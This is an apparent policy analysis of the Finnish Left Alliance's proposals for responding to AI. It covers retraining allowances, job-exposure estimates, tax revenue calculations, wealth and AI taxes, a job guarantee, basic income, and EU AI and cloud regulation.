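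Past attempts suggest that attracting people with little education and low pay will be hard. A 2020 reform tried to do so, but their use of the allowance did not grow significantly. In 2022, the fund joined a letter campaign aimed at people with only compulsory schooling, but few responded. The amount may also have been too low. In 2023, recipients in this group had earned an average of 2,826 euros a month and received 1,201 euros in support, about 42 percent of their former pay.

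To direct the money better, the fund has suggested giving people with little education the allowance for longer and on easier terms, while graduates would get it for less time and under stricter conditions. It has also suggested a flat payment of 1,400 to 1,600 euros a month, which would help low-paid employees most. Another proposal would let people claim the allowance after a temporary contract ends, which is close to the March paper's idea.

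AI complicates the case for excluding graduates. The evaluations followed people who studied long before today's AI tools, but AI now affects office work that requires a degree. If a graduate's occupation shrinks, retraining may bring a larger benefit than it did for past graduates, though nobody has yet shown this. A 2021 review for the social affairs ministry proposed a temporary allowance for sectors in upheaval. Combined with better terms for people with little education, such an allowance would suit the party's purpose better than the old rules, because it could help a translator whose work has disappeared without paying every graduate who wants another degree.

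Union confederations also want more support for adult learning. In its replies to motions at the Left Alliance's party congress, SAK (2025) criticised heavy cuts to adult education at all levels during this term. STTK's election goals (2026) include income support during continuous learning. Akava (2026), the confederation for highly educated employees, proposes making training costs tax-deductible and exploring a Danish-style skills pact on AI. A tax deduction would be simpler to run than an allowance, but it would do little for people who cannot afford to stop working and nothing for those with no taxable income.

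A new allowance would also take time to build. By 2024, the fund was making 89 percent of its payment decisions automatically, but it has since wound down the service and is cutting up to 73 jobs. It warns that amending an existing benefit costs far less than creating a new one. To have the allowance ready before AI displaces many workers, the next government will have to start early in the term and keep the conditions simple enough to check from public registers.

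## Jobs and tax revenue if AI replaces work

Retraining helps only if there is another job to train for. The third package contains measures in case AI replaces work outright: industrial policy, a shift in taxation and a job guarantee, according to KU's *Vasemmistoliitto vaatii lyhyempää työaikaa vastineeksi tekoälyn tuottamasta hyödystä*. Preparing for this is reasonable, but the party has presented one estimate of job losses as a forecast, which it was not. The proposed remedies also differ greatly in how much of the lost revenue they could recover.

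### Two estimates of the jobs at risk

The 20 and 60 percent figures in Jokelainen's March paper come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Finland's Labor Market* (Renault, 2026) puts 19 percent of Finnish workers in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks and is more likely to replace people than to help them. These include software development, finance and secretarial work. Another 39 percent work in occupations where AI is more likely to help, such as teaching and engineering. The remaining 42 percent, including drivers and care workers, are unlikely to notice much change.

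Renault started with an index of how closely AI's abilities match the skills each occupation needs. He added a measure of whether the social, ethical and physical conditions of the work favour keeping a person involved, and applied both to 119 occupations in a 2023 labour survey. "High exposure" means only that an occupation scores above the median. The 19 percent, roughly half a million people, therefore have the most reason to worry, but the figure is not an IMF forecast of job losses.

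The party's other figure is weaker. In the Left Alliance's June release, Jokelainen said Google had estimated that AI would eliminate 100,000 jobs in Finland this decade. A release from around the turn of the year gave the same number without a source. The figure probably comes from Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of AI in Finland* (2024), which Google commissioned. The study estimates that about 100,000 Finnish jobs are highly exposed, meaning that generative AI could automate at least half of the work activities. But it expects AI to affect only about half of these jobs within ten years, assumes that everyone displaced finds other work, and forecasts no change in total employment.

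Jokelainen therefore presented a count of jobs exposed to AI as a forecast of job losses. The study also offers little reassurance, because it assumes, without showing, that all displaced workers will find new jobs. It dates from April 2024, before AI agents could complete long tasks on their own, and was written for a client that sells the technology.

Both studies suggest that office workers face more risk than manual workers. Renault found 26 percent of Finns with higher education in the at-risk group, compared with 12 percent of those with the least schooling. The Journal's *AI is 'likely' behind some slowdown in youth employment in Ireland* cites research estimating that AI could displace 7 percent of Irish jobs, with middle and higher earners particularly exposed. The state loses more tax revenue when better-paid people lose their jobs.

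### What has happened to Finnish jobs so far

According to the March paper, AI is already automating the tasks young people do at the start of their careers. Evidence for this comes from the United States, where employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other occupations after late 2022. Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, repeated that analysis with Finland's incomes register, which contains practically every wage payment in the country. They followed about 1.3 million private-sector employees a month up to September 2025.

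The number of young employees fell slightly, especially among those aged 26 to 30, but it fell about as much in occupations with little exposure to AI as in those with a lot. When Kauhanen and Rouvinen compared occupations within the same firms, young people's employment had, if anything, grown in the more exposed ones. There was no lasting difference in pay. Many Finns were already using AI at work during this period, as the share of employed people who used generative AI at work rose from 20 percent in 2024 to 37 percent in 2025.

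Etla, the institute where both researchers work, credits retirement, retraining within companies and strong protection against dismissal with shielding young people from AI's negative effects, according to Demokraatti's *Työmarkkinoiden rakenne suojannut nuoria tekoälyn kielteisiltä vaikutuksilta* (2026). The study did not test these explanations. French data suggest that protecting existing staff may shift the harm to applicants. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, while fewer contracts ended. Firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms.

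In September, Rouvinen still found no evidence that generative AI had affected Finnish pay or employment (*Tekoälymurros pikemminkin lisää kuin vähentää ihmistyötä*, 2026). He expects the real upheaval to come later and AI to increase the total amount of human work. He sees slow adoption, rather than mass unemployment, as Finland's greatest AI-related risk. The lack of a detected effect on employment is good evidence against claims that AI has already caused Finland's unemployment, but much weaker evidence about the next five years, because the tools are improving quickly and most companies have yet to reorganise around them.

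### Majanen's warning about the public sector

In June 2026 Juha Majanen, the top official at the finance ministry, told the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat that by 2031 Finland would automate the operations of its whole public sector, where about 700,000 people work. He expected most of the staff reductions to come through retirement but said some people would lose their jobs. He said he had realised the previous winter, after Anthropic released new models, that AI could soon replace large numbers of people, and had thought he was in a nightmare. He nevertheless considers the change necessary because the population is ageing and growth is weak. MTV Uutiset's *HS* summarises the interview.

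The government aims to save about a fifth of staff costs. Jarkko Levasma, a finance ministry director, told MTV Uutiset that about a fifth of public administration staff would retire within five years. A fifth of the 700,000 employees is 140,000 posts. If retirements cover all of these, nobody would be dismissed, but the posts would not open to younger people who might have filled them.

Teemu Roos, a professor of computer science at the University of Helsinki, doubts the figure. In Demokraatti's *Tutkija kansliapäällikön tekoäly-hallintohaaveista* (2026), he says that studies typically find productivity gains of only a few percent when organisations adopt AI. The IMF's numbers also cast doubt on the target. Renault puts 10 percent of public employees in the at-risk group, against 23 percent in the private sector, and expects AI to assist more than half of public employees. To save 20 percent,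 the state would have to cut many jobs in which the IMF expects people and AI to work together.

### What the state loses when software replaces an employee

Finland pays for its welfare state largely by taxing work. Demokraatti's *Tekoälymurros taisi tappaa haaveet perustulosta* (2026) points out that consumption taxes depend on work too, because most of what people spend comes from wages.

Suppose a private company pays an employee 45,000 euros a year. At rounded rates close to Finland's current ones, the employer pays another 9,000 euros in social contributions, so the job costs 54,000 euros. The employee pays about 4,500 euros in contributions and 8,000 in income tax. Together, the state, the municipality and the social insurance funds receive 21,500 euros.

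The company then replaces the employee with software that a foreign supplier sells for 14,000 euros a year. The 21,500 euros disappear. Profit rises by 40,000 euros, on which the company pays 20 percent tax, or 8,000 euros. What happens to the rest depends on who owns the company and how much the supplier charges.

| Where the gain goes | New tax revenue | Net change for the public purse |
|---|---|---|
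| The company keeps the profit | €8,000 | −€13,500 |
| A listed company pays it to Finnish shareholders | about €16,200 | −€5,300 |
| An unlisted company pays it to its owner with full dividend relief | €10,400 | −€11,100 |
| The foreign supplier charges €50,000 instead of €14,000 | €800 | −€20,700 |

The last row is the main concern. If a few suppliers can charge nearly as much as the employee used to cost, the profit appears abroad and Finland taxes almost none of it. More of the gain stays with Finnish companies or reaches their customers if suppliers compete hard on price.

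The table leaves out what happens to the employee, which matters even more. If the company keeps the profit and the employee finds another job at the same pay, public finances gain 8,000 euros. If the new job pays 30,000 euros, they lose about 2,000. If the employee stays unemployed and receives 15,000 euros a year in benefits after tax, the loss grows to 28,500.

About half of the lost 21,500 euros is pension contributions. The employee also stops building up a larger pension, so lower pension payments decades later will offset part of this loss. But Finland uses most contributions to pay current pensioners, so it needs the money now.

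The calculation differs in the public sector because taxpayers also stop paying the wage. Replacing the same employee in a public office would save 40,000 euros after the cost of the software, but lose 21,500 in taxes and contributions. If the person finds an equally well-paid job, the new job restores the 21,500 and public finances improve by the full 40,000 euros. If the person stays unemployed, the gain is 18,500 before benefits and 3,500 after them. Majanen's plan therefore depends on the people the state no longer hires finding work elsewhere.

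If 100,000 private employees like the one in the example lost their jobs and stayed unemployed for a year, the cost would be between 2.0 and 3.6 billion euros, depending on where the profit went. This scenario is a stress test rather than a forecast, but even the lower figure would add about a fifth to the savings that parties are already discussing.

In an optimistic estimate by Implement Consulting Group, generative AI could add 20 to 25 billion euros a year to Finland's GDP if companies adopt it widely, but only 4 to 5 billion if adoption comes five years late. At an average tax rate of about 40 percent, the larger gain would raise 8 to 10 billion euros a year in tax revenue. The average rate would fall if most of the gain went to profits, and this possibility is the party's best argument for changing the tax system even if AI makes the country richer.

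### Taxing owners and wealth

KU's report on the packages does not specify any taxes, but the party's March paper proposes a 1 percent tax on millionaires, a single tax scale for earned and capital income, and an end to the dividend relief for owners of unlisted companies. It also proposes raising company tax towards the level in comparable countries. The Orpo government has instead decided to cut the company tax rate from 20 to 18 percent in 2027, which would reduce the 8,000 euros in the example to 7,200.

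The dividend relief is the easiest to judge. An owner of an unlisted company can receive dividends worth up to 8 percent of the company's net assets each year, within a limit, and pay tax on only a quarter of that amount. In the example, the owner pays 2,400 euros in tax on a dividend of 32,000 euros, while a shareholder in a listed company would pay about 8,200. Ending the relief would raise the difference in tax without affecting anyone's decision to use AI.

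Taxing capital income and earned income on a single scale would raise far more. The top rates on earned income are above 50 percent, while capital income is taxed at 30 or 34 percent. If the owner paid 50 percent on the whole dividend, company tax and dividend tax together would raise 24,000 euros, more than the 21,500 the state lost. This works only if the company pays out its profit and its owners live in Finland, because the new scale would not cover foreign investors and dividend tax does not apply to profit that a company keeps.

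Opponents argue that higher taxes would drive wealth and investment abroad. A 1 percent wealth tax takes a quarter of the return on an investment that earns 4 percent a year, before capital income tax. The evidence is mixed. Katrine Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and colleagues found that in Sweden and Denmark, raising the wealth tax by one percentage point reduced the number of wealthy taxpayers by only about 2 percent in the long run. In Switzerland, Marius Brülhart and colleagues found that cutting a canton's wealth tax by one percentage point raised reported wealth by at least 43 percent within six years.

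The Scandinavian result is probably the better guide for Finland, because moving to another canton is much easier than moving to another country, and Swiss taxpayers report their own wealth, which leaves room to understate it. Finland abolished its wealth tax in 2006. A new one would again be difficult to apply to family companies, because their shares have no market price and the owner may not have the cash to pay.

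Danny Yagan's study of the large American dividend tax cut of 2003 found no detectable effect on company investment. This suggests that established companies, which can finance investment from their own profits, would not invest much less if dividend tax rose. Young companies that need new money from Finnish owners are more vulnerable. With a single scale, the state would take 60 percent of the profit in the example. Renault reports that Finnish firms already name a lack of investment as a key obstacle to expanding their use of AI.

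The March paper answers that countries should coordinate to stop tax avoidance and harmful tax competition. Coordination would help, but Finland cannot achieve it alone. A more practical answer is to start with the dividend relief, which favours one form of ownership over another, and to raise rates gradually while watching how investment responds.

Koskela has also proposed using this revenue to balance the budget, and money used to reduce the deficit can't also replace revenue lost to AI. In her August speech, she included the millionaire tax, the end of dividend relief and the single scale in a nine-billion-euro list for balancing the budget. She argued that Finland's overall tax rate had fallen by more than three percentage points in 25 years, which is worth 8 to 9 billion euros a year.

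### Taxing AI itself

Jokelainen's position on taxing AI has shifted over the past year. Around New Year she suggested an automation tax on AI-assisted work to pay for a basic income. In her March paper she warned that taxes aimed at companies that use AI were technically difficult and could discourage useful technology, but she still included examining ways to tax AI-assisted production in her list of measures. In June she called for serious thought about taxing AI's contribution to work.

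By November, Jokelainen was more specific about whom to tax. In KU's *Tekoäly-yhtiöitä on voitava verottaa hyvinvointivaltion kantokyvyn turvaamiseksi, esittää Jessi Jokelainen* (2026), she proposes a tax on the Finnish turnover of foreign technology, data and AI giants, along with a millionaire tax and higher company tax. She prefers common EU rules but wants national measures until those exist. Her model is France, which levies 3 percent on the turnover of large technology companies.

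The March warning and the November proposal conflict less than they seem to, because the warning concerned companies that use AI and the proposal concerns companies that sell it. To tax users, lawmakers would have to define what is being taxed. Bill Gates has suggested charging employer contributions on automated work, as on human work. In the example, the company would pay 9,000 euros a year for having replaced someone. A new competitor that had never employed anyone for the task would pay nothing, unless tax officials could work out how many people it might have hired.

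A tax on sellers avoids that problem, since turnover is fairly easy to measure. It also applies when the profit goes to a foreign supplier, the case in which Finland loses most. But at the French rate of 3 percent, it would raise only 1,500 euros on software that costs 50,000 euros, while public finances lose 20,700 euros. To recover the whole loss, the rate would have to be about 41 percent.

Suppliers could also pass the tax on to Finnish customers, especially those with few alternatives. A turnover tax takes the same share of revenue from a supplier that makes a loss as from one with large profits. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies in this way, and Finland would find that threat harder to withstand alone than as part of the EU.

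Jokelainen argues for acting anyway because the Finnish welfare state would otherwise end up paying for the billions earned by the owners of technology giants. A small turnover tax would be a fair contribution from companies that now pay little tax in Finland. But it can't replace taxes on work, and a heavy tax on AI use would slow the productivity growth that is supposed to fund shorter hours. Taxes on profits and owners' income fit the party's aims better, because they apply to the gain whether or not it comes from AI.

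### The job guarantee

If AI replaces work, tax reform can recover some of the lost revenue, but it can't replace the jobs. The party's 12-month job guarantee would provide jobs for the long-term unemployed, who need them with or without AI. The Finnish government expects unemployment to stay at about 10 percent this year and still be 8.2 percent in 2030 (Valtioneuvosto 2026).

The best evidence comes from Gramatneusiedl, a small municipality near Vienna. In October 2020 the regional employment service began offering a paid job to every resident who had been unemployed for more than a year. Participation was voluntary. Participants had up to two months of preparation, then took a subsidised job, either with an ordinary employer or in a role created for the programme, such as renovation or gardening.

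The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner sorted 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose one person in each pair to start in October 2020 and the other in February 2021. Just before the second group began, those already in the programme had higher incomes, more financial security, more structured days, more social contact and a stronger sense of being valued. Their physical health was no better. Kasy and Lehner also compared the municipality with a weighted average of similar towns and found a large fall in long-term unemployment. Total unemployment fell by almost as much, so the guaranteed jobs do not seem to have pushed many other local people out of work.

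The employment service expected each place to cost about 30,000 euros a year, roughly what it estimated a year of unemployment cost the public. But French government auditors found in 2019 that a similar scheme for the long-term unemployed saved much less in benefits than its supporters had expected, partly because many participants had not been receiving those benefits.

Suppose a guaranteed job in Finland costs 35,000 euros a year, including supervision. If the public sector recovers 20,000 euros of that through taxes, contributions and savings on benefits, the net cost is 15,000 euros per person, or 150 million euros for 10,000 people. If it recovers only 10,000 euros per person, the total rises to 250 million. Guaranteeing jobs for 100,000 people would have a net cost of between 1.5 and 2.5 billion euros a year.

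Finland tried something close to this with the Employment Act of 1987, which obliged the state and municipalities to arrange six months of work for young people and the long-term unemployed who could not find a job. By 1990 long-term unemployment had almost disappeared, although much of the decline was due to a booming economy. Parliament dropped the obligation in the early 1990s, after the recession made the number of people entitled to a job unmanageable.

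That history is a serious concern for a policy meant to protect people from sudden, widespread job losses. The guarantee's cost would rise as more people needed it, just as tax revenue fell. To be credible, it needs money set aside in advance or a rule letting the state borrow for it in a downturn, and KU's report mentions neither.

The job guarantee would also help the 45,000-euro employee only after a long period of unemployment, and the guaranteed job would probably pay much less than the old one. The Austrian results support the guarantee as a remedy for long-term unemployment, where much of the harm comes from isolation and loss of routine. They provide little evidence on whether participants later move into ordinary jobs, and none on office workers displaced by AI. Public employers would also have to create thousands of temporary posts while the finance ministry was trying to cut their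 staff costs by a fifth.

### Active industrial policy

Industrial policy means that the state supports particular industries instead of leaving investment entirely to the market. The state can offer grants, loans and tax credits, buy shares, fund research or promise to be an early customer. The purpose of industrial policy in the third package is to maintain employment. KU's report does not name the industries or give a budget.

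Renault notes that young AI companies in Finland can get public funding early on but struggle to expand later. The state could help promising Finnish companies grow by investing in them alongside private owners and taking a share of the profits. This would give it revenue that doesn't depend on wages. It could also lose its investment, because officials are not reliably better than investors at choosing companies that will succeed.

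However, a growing AI industry would not necessarily employ many people. A data centre needs a great deal of capital and electricity but few staff once it is running. If jobs are the aim, the state would do better to judge each project by its cost per lasting job. At 200,000 euros per job, 100 million euros would create 500 jobs. On the assumptions above, the same money could give between 4,000 and 6,700 people a guaranteed job for a year. The 500 jobs might last for decades and pay far better, so they could still be the better use of the money. But industrial policy is too slow and too expensive per job to handle a sudden rise in unemployment.

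The work most likely to survive AI may also lie outside industry. Renault finds that personal care, personal services and driving have little exposure to AI. Construction, home care and the renovation of public buildings could employ more people within a year or two if the state paid for them. However, a displaced accountant would need retraining for these jobs and might not want one.

### Basic income and the question of who pays for it

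Jokelainen herself proposes basic income as a response to AI-related unemployment, but KU's account of the packages does not mention it. Her March paper proposes a broad trial in the next parliamentary term that would include employees, students and entrepreneurs as well as unemployed people. Finland would then merge its basic benefits into one. In the 2030s it would introduce an unconditional payment to everyone of working age, while keeping earnings-related benefits and the housing allowance.

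She argues that the present system sorts people into fixed categories, such as employee, student or entrepreneur, while more and more people belong to several at once. Someone who loses an office job to AI might do short contracts while studying, and a basic income would save them from applying for a new benefit each time their situation changed. In her speech to the summer meeting, she rejected the claim that unconditional money makes people passive, citing a three-year German study in which most recipients kept working full time.

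Finland's basic income trial paid 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month in 2017 and 2018. In the main comparison year they worked 78 days on average, about six more than the comparison group, and they reported better well-being. The rules for other unemployed people changed during the trial, which may explain part of the difference. The results still weaken the fear that a modest basic income would make unemployed people stop looking for work. They don't show how employees would react to the higher taxes needed to fund it, because nobody in the trial had to pay them.

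The main difficulty with a basic income is funding it. Paying 560 euros a month to some 3.3 million people of working age would cost about 22 billion euros a year before savings on other benefits. Most people with jobs would pay the money back through higher income tax. Pasi Moisio, a research professor at the Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare, told Demokraatti that supporters contradict themselves when they justify basic income by saying there will be less work, but propose to fund it largely by taxing work and income more.

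The objection is strong against a basic income financed mainly from wages, and Jokelainen's automation tax was an attempt to answer it. At a rate close to France's, a tax on AI companies would cover only a tiny part of the cost. Taxes on capital could cover more, but Koskela has already listed the main ones as ways to reduce the deficit. Timo Furuholm, another of the party's MPs, asks in his Åbo Underrättelser column *Vem drar nytta av AI:s fördelar?* how Finland will finance the welfare state if technology creates more of the value, but he leaves the question open. A job guarantee is easier to afford at first because it covers only the long-term unemployed, but it would need the same new tax base if AI replaced work on the scale Jokelainen fears.

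## EU rules and European AI capacity

In the earlier tax example, Finland lost the most revenue when a foreign software supplier charged nearly as much as the replaced employee had cost. The fourth package addresses that risk. According to KU, the Left Alliance wants Europe to keep control of how AI is developed and used, and profits made in the EU to stay there. That would help European public finances, but it would shorten the Finnish working week only if AI also became cheaper or its price more predictable.

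### How a foreign fee reduces free time

The worker in the earlier example produces 2,000 euros' worth of output in a 40-hour week, or 2,200 with AI. If the company rents the AI from abroad for F euros per employee per week, 200 − F euros are left for workers, owners and the state to divide. If employees take all of that as time off, the working week shortens by 40 × (200 − F) / 2,200 hours.

| Weekly fee per employee | Left to divide | New working week |
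|---|---|---|
| None | €200 | 36.4 hours |
| €10 | €190 | 36.5 hours |
| €50 | €150 | 37.3 hours |
| €100 | €100 | 38.2 hours |
| €150 | €50 | 39.1 hours |

An ordinary chatbot subscription costs less than 10 euros a week, so light users lose little. AI agents that run for hours and are billed by use can cost far more.

The supplier's nationality does not affect this calculation. A French supplier that charges 100 euros leaves the Finnish company with as much money as an American supplier at the same price, and France, not Finland, taxes most of the profit. If the French supplier charged 120 euros, the Finnish employee would work 22 minutes a week longer than with the American supplier at 100 euros.

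A better argument for European capacity is that it could limit later price increases. Suppose the company shortens the week to 38.2 hours and the supplier then raises its fee from 100 to 150 euros. The company loses 50 euros per employee every week and can't easily ask its staff to return to longer hours. A good European alternative would limit such increases even for companies that never switched to it, if switching was cheap enough to be a real threat.

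### The AI Act and the delayed duties

The EU's main law on AI, the AI Act, has been in force since August 2024 and sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as reading employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. For high-risk uses, such as recruitment, suppliers must manage the risks, document the system and make human oversight possible. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties on documentation and copyright, with further safety duties for the most powerful models. American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU must follow the same rules.

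The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date covers uses such as recruitment, and the second covers AI built into products such as machinery. If the 2028 budget funded the Left Alliance's trial of shorter hours, the first set of duties would take effect just before the trial began.

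KU's report does not explain what "better" EU regulation would include. In its 2024 paper, the Left Alliance asked for binding transparency rules for large language models, with significant penalties. It also asked the EU to apply the Digital Markets Act, its law on dominant online platforms, to cloud services, and to let competition authorities break up companies that have become too dominant. These competition measures matter more for shorter hours than the AI Act does, because the Act regulates safety and rights and does little about what suppliers charge.

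### The planned law on cloud services

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), the law is meant to address the EU's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign providers of cloud and AI services. The aim is to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years. The law would also create four levels of assurance for cloud services that public bodies buy. At the higher levels, assessors would look at who controls the provider, its subcontractors and the development of its software.

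Those levels are relevant to a demand in the Left Alliance's March paper that sensitive personal data not be kept on foreign servers. Moving the servers to Finland would not be enough, because American law enforcement can demand data from American companies even when they store it outside the United States, as ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* explains. To get the protection it wants, the party would need rules on both where the data is stored and who controls the provider.

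The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the law. In November, the two members leading Parliament's work on it proposed a single EU standard instead of 27 national ones. They also proposed extending the assessments to the critical activities of private companies in critical sectors, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*.

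### LUMI and the gigafactories

Finland already hosts the kind of public computing the party wants more of. In 2024 the party cited the LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani as the best example of shared, open AI development, Kansan Uutiset reported. Its successor, LUMI-AI, should have ten times as much AI capacity when it arrives in the second half of 2027. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, will own it and pay half of the €387.8 million contract. A consortium of Finland and five other countries will pay the rest, according to CSC's *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*.

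The machine is part of the LUMI AI Factory, one of 19 such centres in Europe, which also helps companies develop AI. CSC, the Finnish state-backed computing centre that runs it, will offer these services free to start-ups, smaller companies and academic researchers, but will charge large companies. A small Finnish firm could therefore develop its own tool without paying a foreign cloud company. But according to the group's 2024 paper, developers often train a model on a public supercomputer and then run it on the large technology companies' clouds, because nobody else offers a comparable service. In that case, the fees for everyday use still go abroad.

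Under the EU's larger plan, companies would build up to seven "AI gigafactories", at an estimated 4 to 5 billion euros each. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives their minimum size as 75,000 advanced chips at four sites and 100,000 at the other three, or 600,000 in all. The EU and member states would promise to buy computing time rather than pay for construction directly. Those promises make it easier for the companies to raise private money.

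Most of the public money is uncertain. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the think tank Open Future, reports that the EU has committed 1 billion euros and that another 4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. The full number of chips also depends on the 4 billion. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the four smaller sites would start at a third of their final minimum size and the larger ones at up to half, so the first phase might provide about 250,000 chips.

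The four largest American spenders plan to invest far more. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts planned capital spending in 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is up to $740 billion, or about 640 billion euros. The last column of the table shows how long the four companies would take to spend each European sum.

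| European programme | Budget | Status | Time for the four companies to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI-AI supercomputer | €388 million | Contract signed | 5 hours |
| Gigafactories, first EU share | €1 billion | Committed | 14 hours |
| Gigafactories, all public money | Up to €10 billion | Mostly undecided | 6 days |
| Gigafactories, with private money | About €30 billion | Hoped for | 17 days |

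The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the American totals include spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and on services sold worldwide. Europe also doesn't need to match American spending to give Finnish companies an alternative. But with budgets this small, the EU can't expect to replace American suppliers within a few years.

The gigafactories may not keep much of the profit in Europe either. Their operators can sign up large American cloud companies as main customers, which they need because European demand may be too low at first. The services those companies sell from the sites may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. Open Future sees a tension between this and the project's aim of reducing dependence on the same companies.

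Doubts about demand have grown since the summer. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays a report that few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The tender calls for an equal split between training and using models, but industry experts estimate demand at about 30 percent training and 70 percent use. Use matters much more for shorter working hours, because ordinary employers pay for it every week.

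In one of the bids, Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia and three other companies plan linked centres in Oulu, Finland, and in Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Nokia's *European technology leaders form AI Gigafactory Northern consortium* (2026). Nokia argues that the region's cool climate and low-carbon electricity suit data centres.

### Chips, energy, staff and Mistral's model

Chips are Europe's weakest point. The EU makes less than 10 percent of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). Bull, which is owned by the French state, will build LUMI-AI, but the processors come from the American company AMD. For the gigafactories, the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD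 and two other American companies, Nvidia and Qualcomm. European computing centres would therefore still send a large part of their budgets to the United States.

Energy is a smaller obstacle, at least nationally. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, a site with 100,000 chips draws 150 megawatts and uses about 1.3 terawatt-hours a year. One gigafactory would add between 1 and 2 percent to Finland's annual electricity consumption of a little over 80 terawatt-hours, which is manageable for the country but a lot for one local grid. The party's own goals conflict here, because its 2024 paper also calls for limits on the energy use of AI.

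Building a competitive model takes specialists whom American companies also want to hire, but Europe has some of them. In late October the Paris company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own servers, so Mistral can't switch that copy off or raise its price, although the licence may still restrict how companies use it.

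Running Large 4 still costs money. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so a company would need five chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. Most small firms would have to rent that capacity, and those that shared the party's aims would prefer a European provider.

The strongest public models still come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. But a somewhat weaker model can allow shorter hours if it costs less. Suppose a European model raises a worker's output by 8 percent and costs 40 euros a week, while a stronger model raises it by 10 percent and costs 100 euros. The European model leaves the company 120 euros to divide instead of 100, enough for a week of 37.8 hours instead of 38.2. This could work for summarising documents or answering routine letters. In programming, the stronger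 model could still be worth its higher price because it may finish jobs that a weaker one can't.

### Whether strict rules hold back European suppliers

Critics argue that the party's two demands conflict because stricter rules make it harder for European companies to grow. A legal duty that costs 1 million euros to meet takes 1 percent of the revenue of a supplier with sales of 100 million euros, but a negligible share of the revenue of a very large American company.

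Rules that favour European suppliers also cost customers money. A study by the think tank ECIPE estimates that the proposed cloud law would cost the EU 115 billion euros over ten years, compared with the Commission's upper estimate of 18 billion. CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, paid for the study. The estimate ranges from 35.6 to 233 billion euros depending on how widely the strict levels apply, and it does not count the value of better security or independence, as InfoCom's *Η Ευρώπη θέλει τεχνολογική απεξάρτηση, οι αμερικανικοί κολοσσοί προειδοποιούν* (2026) notes.

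Under the central estimate, Finland would pay about 1.8 billion euros, or 180 million a year, if its share of the cost matched its share of the EU economy. It might pay more, because the providers able to meet the strictest levels are mainly in France and Germany.

Supporters of the law reply that Europe's problem is size rather than a lack of ideas. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) reports that the two lead members of parliament want public purchasing to help European providers grow. A single standard would let a Finnish provider qualify once and sell in every member state. ECIPE's own figures partly support the case for independence, since 69 percent of the estimated cost comes from moving and rewriting software built on existing systems, and if leaving is that expensive, suppliers have considerable power to raise prices.

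The reply is convincing for common standards and competition rules, which help new suppliers enter the market. It is weaker for strict ownership rules on ordinary office software, where higher prices would reduce the gain that employees hope to take as shorter hours. The party could avoid most of the conflict by asking for the strictest levels only where a leak or shutdown would do serious harm, such as in patient records, and letting other employers choose the cheapest suitable tool.

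### What Finland can decide alone

| Issue | Finland alone | With EU agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | National money for LUMI and the gigafactories | The EU's share and its next long-term budget |
| Public purchasing | Which AI services public bodies buy, within EU procurement law | Common levels of assurance for cloud services |
| AI at work | Stronger protection for employees than the AI Act gives | Changes to the AI Act and its dates |
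| Market power | Enforcement of national competition law | Applying the Digital Markets Act to cloud services |
| Tax on AI profits | A national tax on suppliers' turnover | A common EU tax |
| Data centres | Permits, grid connections and electricity tax, within EU limits | Faster permits under the planned cloud law |

The AI Act expressly lets member states protect employees more strongly than it does, so a Finnish government could give workers more say over AI without waiting for the EU. Finland could also fund open Finnish-language models like FinGPT3, which developers trained on the LUMI supercomputer with public money.

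On most of the other EU measures, Finland has one vote among 27 countries and about 1 percent of the EU's population. Every government must approve the long-term budget and a common tax. Finland could block either, but couldn't get more money for AI that way. Even in opposition at home, the Left Alliance can vote on the cloud law through its members of the European Parliament.

EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets a deadline of 3 December for bids for the three larger gigafactories. It extends the deadline for the four smaller ones to 4 February 2027, so that member states can finish their budget procedures and commit funds. Both dates fall before the April election, so the Orpo government will probably make Finland's initial funding commitment before the Left Alliance has a chance to enter government.
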